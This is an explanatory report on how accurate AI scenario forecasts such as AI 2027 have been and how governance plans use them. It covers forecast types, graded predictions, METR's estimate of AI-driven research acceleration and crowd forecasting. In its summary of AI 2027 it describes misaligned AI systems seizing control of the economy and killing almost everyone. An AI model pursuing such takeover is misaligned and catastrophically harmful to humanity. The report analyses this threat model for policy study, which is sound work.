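# How reliable are AI scenario forecasts as a basis for governance plans?

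## What is a scenario forecast, and how do governance plans use one?

A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could unfold. Energy companies, climate scientists and defence planners have long used scenarios to prepare for futures they cannot predict, often without assigning a probability to any scenario. A scenario forecast is a scenario that its writers present as a prediction, usually the single path they think most likely, with dates and numbers attached. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example in artificial intelligence. It follows an invented company that goes, in about two and a half years, from unreliable software assistants to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

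AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that guide how people build and use AI. People who draft these rules often have to act before they know what AI will be able to do, so they use forecasts. The kind of forecast they use matters a great deal.

### From a single date to a recommended future

The simplest kind is the point forecast, which gives one date or number. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) by early 2027. A date like that is hard to use without a stated probability. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had to ask in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* how likely Anthropic thought this was, because only some of the company's wording suggested better than even odds.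 A median date is clearer. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027 and a former OpenAI researcher, gave December 2030 as his median for AGI, meaning he thought it was as likely to arrive before that date as after it.

A probability distribution spreads the forecaster's belief across the possible dates. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, put a 10% chance on full automation of coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Quoting only "2032" leaves out most of this forecast, including the 10% chance that coding would be fully automated within eighteen months of the forecast.

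Exploratory scenarios describe possible futures without predicting which one will happen. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, contains five, each with two endings, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. CFG started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up the whole of AI research at least threefold, and whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, it removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, then grouped the rest by similarity. It dropped one combination, powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download) without large-scale misuse, because the misuse cases were more relevant to policymakers, though it said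 the combination was not unlikely. This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but it means the number of bad endings in the set is not a measure of risk. CFG notes that the UK government used the same method for its AI 2030 scenarios.

A prescriptive scenario shows what its authors think should happen, as realistically as they can. One example is *AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It is subtitled "Plan A" because it is "a recommendation, not a prediction", and in it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

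These last kinds look much alike on the page. CFG's plateau scenario and AI 2027 both have an invented leading company and dated chapters, and both are written confidently in the present tense. Only the notes on method show whether the authors believe the story, so a reader who skips them can easily mistake a stress test for a prediction.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues began work on the scenario in early 2024, more than a year before publication. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (wargames in which players take the parts of companies and governments) and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

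The scenario came with research supplements, but its story is only partly based on the models in them. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the team forecast computing power early and used those forecasts directly in the text. The models of when AI would automate coding, and of how fast progress would go after that, came later. By then, moving the story by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so those models mostly served to explain the team's reasoning, though they did affect the spacing of the milestones.

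In the scenario, the AI systems of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, get better at coding through 2026 and start to speed up AI research. In early 2027 China steals the company's leading model. Over that year, each advance in automated research speeds up the next until the research produces superintelligence. Meanwhile, staff notice signs that the systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. A committee of company and government people then votes on whether to keep racing or slow down. In the race ending, misaligned systems gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the company has only a few months to spare, but it switches to a safer way of building AI and the new method works.

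*AI 2027* has two endings. Its authors wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. They added the other to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming more certain than they were. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that they had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but found none that seemed realistic. Neither ending is a proposal. In the scenario's *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland deny mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true. They add that they hope what they depict does not happen.

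The team's aim, as Lifland describes it, was looser than the word "forecast" might suggest. They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. On the large matters (the timing, the misalignment, the government's involvement), they tried to write what they thought most likely. They filled in smaller details knowing that each was improbable. They also couldn't simply pick the most likely event for every month, because that would make the story too calm. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the most likely story for each month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event over thirty months is about 60%.

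### The most likely year and the median

The year in the title has caused more confusion than anything else in the scenario. 2027 was roughly the authors' collective mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI, while their individual medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. The mode can fall before the median because forecasts of this sort are skewed toward later dates. A technology that does not yet exist cannot have arrived in the past, but it could arrive very late or never. A small made-up distribution shows the effect.

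| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 | 6% | 69% |
| 2032 | 5% | 74% |
| 2033–2040 | 14% | 88% |
| After 2040, or never | 12% | |

No year is more likely than 2027 in this example, yet the forecaster gives a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027. The cumulative probability first passes 50% during 2029, so that year is the median. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, contains real forecasts with this shape. It estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding work of the company's best engineer far faster and more cheaply. All its models put 2027 among the most likely years, but Lifland's overall median was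 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050.

When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its median dates with the year the group had earlier called most likely and reported the difference as a delay. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group objected that this comparison exaggerated a real delay, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Readers were likely to remember 2027 because it was in the scenario's name, even if the footnotes gave other dates. By the authors' own count, measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure that Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later revised to about 75% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

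### Pooled forecasts, conditions and milestones

An aggregate forecast pools many people's or models' estimates into one, for example by taking the median. The supplement on timelines includes an aggregate of just three professional forecasters, whose median for the superhuman coder was 2033. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a very large survey of AI researchers in which the median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The same survey's estimate for the full automation of labour was 2116, so the wording of the question can move an aggregate by decades.

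Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a stated action or event occurs, rather than what will happen overall. The conditions are often easy to overlook. Lifland and Jurkovic, for example, assumed no large catastrophe, no serious disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. The last assumption matters a great deal for governance, because a government that wants to slow AI development would be consulting a forecast that assumes nobody does so. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain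 that telling an official an event has a 20% chance does little to help the official judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

Many AI forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure that the evaluation organisation METR introduced. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In early 2025 the best public model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person that long. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling about every four and a half months, and then had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of work, about ten doublings away, which a steady trend would reach around the end of 2028. Lifland's was ten years of work, which takes about sixteen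 doublings and moves the date to 2031. (Their full model also allowed for the trend to bend and for other delays.) The gap of more than two years comes entirely from their different guesses about the horizon required, since the data are the same. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, and they began to look for other measures.

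Two later milestones recur in the group's work. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The definitions have shifted a little over time, so dates forecast in different years don't always refer to quite the same milestone. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanied AI 2027, a SAR also had to be faster than the best human researcher and cheap enough to run in many copies.

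Takeoff is the period in which AI's contribution to AI research speeds up further progress. In the group's later model, AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, and then improves itself without human researchers. In AI 2027, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. At the end of 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance to a transition that fast and a 60% chance to one of under three years.

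### What governance plans take from forecasts

The most visible use of forecasts is to argue that action is urgent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They used this forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their argument also depends on the premise that companies are not on track to align such a system, which someone could reject while accepting the dates. An argument from urgency can hold even if the forecast is quite wrong, since a modest chance of early arrival may be reason enough to prepare.

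Errors in a forecast matter more when a plan uses it to set dates. If a plan says that a treaty must be in force, or a laboratory secure against foreign spies, before AI reaches some level, it needs an estimate of the year AI will reach that level. AI 2040 needs such a date because its governments must act before superintelligence, which would otherwise arrive in 2030. Forecasts also affect how often officials should assess AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. But they think some policies can do without a date. Workforce policy, for instance, can respond to job losses as they appear.

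Instead of a date, a plan can use a trigger, which is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a planned action or a review of the plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers that should make planners revisit any assumption of slow progress: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and automation of more than half of AI research. A forecast helps planners choose triggers mainly by putting events in order. An official who thinks the dates in AI 2027 are absurd may still accept that the automation of AI research would come before superintelligence, and decide to watch for that automation.

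The remaining use is to test whether a policy would still work if events followed a given storyline. CFG wrote its scenarios for this purpose. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, describes a simple version that combines three possible dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, then checks how a strategy fares in each of the nine combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. When two researchers, Hua and Belfield, examined whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI developed, they had 486 possible combinations and mostly took the variables one at a time. A storyline doesn't have to be likely to be useful for this kind of test. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want officials to treat AGI in the same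 way.

Anyone who builds a plan on a scenario forecast therefore needs to know how accurate such forecasts have been, especially if the plan uses their dates. They also need to know how far the predicted path constrains the actors who read about it. AI 2027 seems to allow that a few people's choice could matter a great deal, because its outcome depends on one committee's vote, yet it predicts that the committee will choose the race. The remaining decision is how much of the plan, if any, should rest on the forecast.

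## How accurate have AI scenario forecasts been so far?

AI 2027 has the most detailed record of any AI scenario, mainly because its authors included many numbers and later checked them. Two older works have less detailed records: "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI. All three were more accurate about what AI systems would be able to do than about how people and governments would respond. Their dates are harder to judge. Progress was slower than AI 2027 predicted for most of the period, but by November 2026 there was some evidence that it had moved ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most to the story.

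### The pace of progress

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the scenario with a "pace of progress" multiplier. For each measurable prediction, they estimate how fast reality has moved along the path that the scenario laid out. A multiplier of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. OpenAI's valuation shows how this works. It stood at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and in the scenario valuations reached $500 billion by June. OpenAI got there in October. A rise that took two or three months in the story took about six in reality, so the multiplier is a little under a half. (Lifland has given it as 44%.)

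Their first grading, in February 2026, covered the predictions for 2025.

| Category | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Length of coding task (80% time horizon) | The path of the authors' 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace, or 0.66 times, depending on the curve |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
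| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Speed-up of AI research by AI | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Well behind |

The result for time horizons has two values because the published graph contained an error. Progress was a third slower than the curve on that graph predicted, and slightly faster than in a central run of the model that was supposed to have produced the curve. Both comparisons are defensible, but readers who planned around the graph in 2025 saw only the incorrect curve.

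The worst grade, 17%, went to "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, which drives the second half of the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the low grade mostly to overestimating uplift in early 2025. They now think it took until the end of the year to reach the level they had assumed at the start. That would make it eight or nine months late, which is bad but much less bad than 17% suggests. Nobody measures uplift directly. A METR trial found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, while Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up on coding in a survey.

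The overall figure of about 65% comes from averaging by category, which gave a pace of between 58% and 66%. The fifteen individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and they were more interested in what AI could do with that power. Their reason is sensible, and choosing the method with the lower result counts in their favour, but the choice of average changed the result by up to 26 percentage points.

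At 65% of the predicted pace, 24 months of the scenario take about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65). The scenario starts in April 2025, and its takeoff lasts through all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after the start. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 shows that the takeoff would instead last from late 2027 to mid-2029. It would finish around the end of 2029 at 58% of the predicted pace, and in late 2028 at 75%.

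This calculation assumes that the multiplier stays constant throughout the scenario, which is doubtful because most of the progress in the scenario's 2027 comes from AI speeding up its own development. If that feedback begins, the remaining events could happen much faster than the multiplier implies, and if it doesn't, they may never happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted for one change in pace, an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, and put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

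By August 2026 the estimate had risen to about 75%, within a range of 70% to 90%. The AI Futures Project had changed the test in the meantime, however. It dropped the old benchmark predictions, which had gone badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had gone mostly well. It also began to estimate uplift inside the companies separately from uplift for the public. So it is hard to tell how much of the ten-point rise came from faster progress. If the pace stayed at 75%, the group calculated, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. (An Automated Coder, or AC, is an AI for which the leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

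People outside the project have also checked the scenario, using looser methods. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an informal review from autumn 2025, found that everything predicted for August had come true by the end of September. This implies that five months of predicted progress after publication took about six months, or about 83% of the predicted pace.

A tracker run by someone with no connection to the authors follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. AI agents gather the evidence every week, and the maintainer approves each change of status. In spring 2026 the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The maintainer's headline figure was that 27 of 53, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 that were emerging or not yet testable raises the figure to 27 of 31, or 87%,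 so the scenario's apparent accuracy depends heavily on whether those predictions are counted.

Its maintainer also noticed that predictions about security and governance were coming true earlier than predictions about benchmarks. The main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before AI 2027 predicted a model would have comparable skill. AI seems to have improved unevenly, and a widely used coding test seems to have been a poor guide to its skill at hacking. The maintainer describes this as risks arriving before capabilities, but finding such flaws is also a capability.

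### How the authors changed their dates

The AI 2027 team's own forecasts show how it interpreted new evidence, and its dates were already moving later when the scenario was published. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing, and suggests reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case. The team's medians moved later again during 2025, and around the end of that year Kokotajlo expected coding automation in late 2029.

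Then the forecasts turned round.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons for the April change. Progress looked faster on a new version of METR's time-horizon tests, and new models had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last revision relies a good deal on judgement, and it changed the level of capability required rather than the estimated rate of progress.

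In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone and added two other ways to estimate the date, one from the growth of coding uplift and one from the growth of AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging, although it admitted that it might have unconsciously favoured parameters that confirmed its views. The inputs were loose enough to allow this. For example, Kokotajlo estimated current coding uplift at 2, from evidence that ranged from 1.04 (the low end of a second METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards) to 4 (a survey of Anthropic's staff).

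In August, the authors also slightly changed what they were forecasting. They had never settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI progress, and different authors had assumed different things. From then on, all the dates were conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. This probably explains a little of the change in the dates.

A government that had based its plans on Kokotajlo's January median would have lost about two years of preparation time by August. The ranges would have been a better guide. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% range for the Automated Coder of January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland gave one of June 2027 to October 2070. Each forecaster's January median was still inside his August range. Frequent revision isn't in itself a sign of bad forecasting, and forecasters who never changed their dates in 2026 would have needed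 to explain why. But the size of the changes shows that the median was too unstable for governments to rely on heavily.

The biggest change came less than three months later, when the November forecast put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. Lifland and colleagues said the largest single reason for the change was a new METR report.

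### METR's estimate and the five-month surprise

METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and whether AI was the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, gives the main figures. METR relied publicly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps" 80% of the current acceleration.

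Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. (An acceleration from 1 to 1.9 adds 0.9, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7.) In AI 2027, progress does not reach that speed until five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model, which used Kokotajlo's parameters, had put the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 below 4%.

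The world can be moving at 75% of the scenario's pace and also be five months ahead of it because the two figures measure different things. The 75% is an average over many indicators since April 2025, including valuations and public opinion. The five-month lead is for one quantity at one moment, though that quantity had the worst grade in February.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to find better methods about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers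 also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so speeding up discovery two or three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find over time. Cotra's rough guess is that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and staff there informally report a factor of about twelve.

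The same reasoning applies to AI 2027, in which AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Using Cotra's proportions, that would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, slightly less than 1.7. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast, and the real speedup would be well below the scenario's instead of above it.

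There are other reasons to be cautious about the estimate. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The scores come from well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it is unclear how far they apply to messier work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

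Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted parts include the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR takes no payment from the companies it studies. But METR depends on those companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could put that access at risk. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

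Not all of the redactions suggest exaggeration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report Anthropic published in August with its private version. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

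Public data partly supports the forecasts of faster AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures in April. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. People developed that technique, so the acceleration doesn't prove that AI is speeding up research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its earlier rate. That argument is hard to sustain once internal models are included.

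If a model gives an outcome less than a 4% chance and a noisy measurement then suggests that it has happened, the model may be wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion. For one of their new forecasts, they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and these gave a median of February 2027 for a SAR. That forecast therefore rests on futures they had thought very unlikely. Adding the condition that AI's effect had been only 1.2 times in May pushed the dates later. They also used several simpler extrapolations that did not depend on the model. Most of these pointed to the second half of 2027, and one pointed to mid-2028.

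Mowshowitz thinks the group moved in the right direction but too far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mowshowitz also wonders why anyone needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. This is a fair question for forecasters who rely on public data, though the companies' statements were hard to distinguish from salesmanship until someone independent had looked at the numbers.

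### Two older scenarios

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year scenario for 2022 to 2026, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He expected language models to do better when they reasoned in steps, developers to use much more computing power to run models, training runs to cost $100 million, and the United States to restrict exports of AI chips. All of this happened, and few people were predicting it in 2021.

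"What 2026 Looks Like" did worse on persuasion. Kokotajlo expected AI to become a powerful tool for propaganda and censorship, and the internet to split into ideological blocs. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. He has also warned against reading too much into the scenario's earlier success. It mostly extended business-as-usual trends, whereas AI 2027 does so for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo said it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the older scenario did when he spoke.

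Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an arms race between the United States and China. It also predicted that the American government would take over the effort to build superintelligence, in what Aschenbrenner called "The Project". By the essay's second anniversary, several people had tried to score it. On one live scorecard, three themes are on track (the growth of capabilities, the pace of scaling and the level of investment), two are still open (AGI by 2027 and The Project), and one is wrong. The theme marked wrong is the prediction that openly available models would fade. Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 and Qwen were only three to six months behind the best in the world, by the scorecard's estimate. That verdict is contested because Chinese developers have trained their models partly on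 the outputs of stronger American ones, so Aschenbrenner may have been right that they would struggle to keep up by themselves.

Claude did most of the work in another evaluation, from March 2026, checking the essay's main claims against evidence it found on the web. The evaluation listed revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. Readers objected that this was within a factor of two and that the deadline was still three months away, and the person running the evaluation agreed that the mark was harsh. A more serious complaint was that the first version had said too little about China. Leaving out the predicted arms race made the essay easier to grade, but it also made the grade less useful, because the race is central to the essay's political argument. After it was added, readers disagreed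 about whether that prediction was right. Some saw no sign of a large Chinese state effort to build AGI, while others pointed out that Chinese companies had become far more competitive since 2024.

AI 2027 has a similar weakness. It predicted that in mid-2026 China's government would merge the country's AI projects and put enormous resources into them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this has not happened, although the scenario's predicted gap of about six months between the best Chinese and American models was close to the seven months the group later measured. The scenario also gave its leading American company a lead of three to nine months over domestic rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at zero to two months in February 2026. It also described the company's security as good enough to stop professional criminals and disloyal insiders, but the AI Futures Project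 doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI meets that standard.

The largest numerical error in the August grading was in public salience, meaning how much ordinary people think about AI as an issue. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase. They suspect they picked the wrong survey, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it was a year earlier. They may be right, but social predictions are generally harder to grade than predictions of benchmark scores, which can be checked against a test result. People can argue for years about whether the public has noticed AI, or whether China has woken up to AI's importance.

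Capabilities and investment also have trend lines that forecasters can extend, which helps explain why the scenarios did better on them. Revenue partly fits this pattern. AI 2027's revenue figure was slightly low, and revenue later grew further beyond the predicted path, while Aschenbrenner's figure was too high as of March. Propaganda, public attention and government behaviour had no such trend lines, so the writers had to imagine what people would do. Officials therefore have much less reason to rely on a scenario's account of how Congress or Beijing will react to technical milestones than on its forecasts of the milestones themselves.

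### How far the record can be trusted

AI 2027's own authors have done most of the grading of its predictions. They publish their spreadsheets and sometimes grade themselves harshly, but they still decide which sentences count as predictions and what would make them correct. Independent checks only partly solve this problem, because they use many of the same sources, including the authors' own grades. Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that their description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was an easy prediction and was already true when they published it.

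The sample is also tiny. Kokotajlo led two of the three scenarios, Aschenbrenner came from the same company, and all three expected fast progress, so one fast period makes them all look good and should not count as three separate successes. The choice of which scenarios to grade also biases the record. People grade *Situational Awareness* because it became famous, and it would be less famous if AI had stalled in 2025. Nobody has made a comparable effort to grade the scenarios that few people read, including those that predicted a plateau.

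The AI 2027 predictions that can be checked so far come from the less dramatic part of the scenario. Their outcomes provide little evidence about whether automated research leads to superintelligence within a year, or whether the resulting systems turn against their makers. Some observers think that believers in explosive progress and believers in gradual progress expect much the same events until AI is very advanced. Lifland disagrees, and expects careful observers to find useful evidence before then, though perhaps nothing obvious enough to settle the matter. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

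## Do pooled expert and crowd forecasts do better?

For ordinary questions, the evidence supports preferring a forecast pooled from hundreds of people to one team's scenario. But most large panels and crowds have underestimated AI progress, and over the past two years many of them were further from the actual pace than AI 2027 was.

### Why pooling helps, and where it stops

Pooling works because people's mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has variance s² (roughly, its average squared size), and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the error in their average is then

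s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

Adding the n individual variances to the n(n − 1) covariances between pairs, each equal to rs², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, s²[(1 − r)/n + r]. The (1 − r)/n term shrinks as more people join, but the r term stays the same.

With 100 people and r = 0, the variance falls to s²/100, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) is a tenth of one person's. With r = 0.5, the variance is s²(0.005 + 0.5), or 0.505s², and the typical error is 71% of one person's. This crowd is about as good as two people whose errors are independent. Ten people with the same correlation would have a variance of 0.55s², so adding another ninety reduces the error only slightly.

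Forecasters' errors become correlated when they read the same papers, talk to the same people or extrapolate the same trend. The spread between their forecasts reflects only the errors they don't share, so close agreement may mean that they are right or just that they relied on the same source.

AGI forecasters seem to revise their dates in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* compares the dates that individual forecasters have given over time. In 2023 and 2024, they moved their dates earlier. Almost all who revised in 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They may all have been responding sensibly to the same news, but that is still a reason not to treat their forecasts as independent.

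Outside AI, crowds have a good forecasting record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Pooling can also fail when the newcomers are much worse forecasters than the people already in the group. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes everyone has the same variance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points below the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them.

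### The tournament of 2022

The best evidence on experts and skilled forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers wanted to reward both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

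By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute graded the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of these questions concerned AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
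| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

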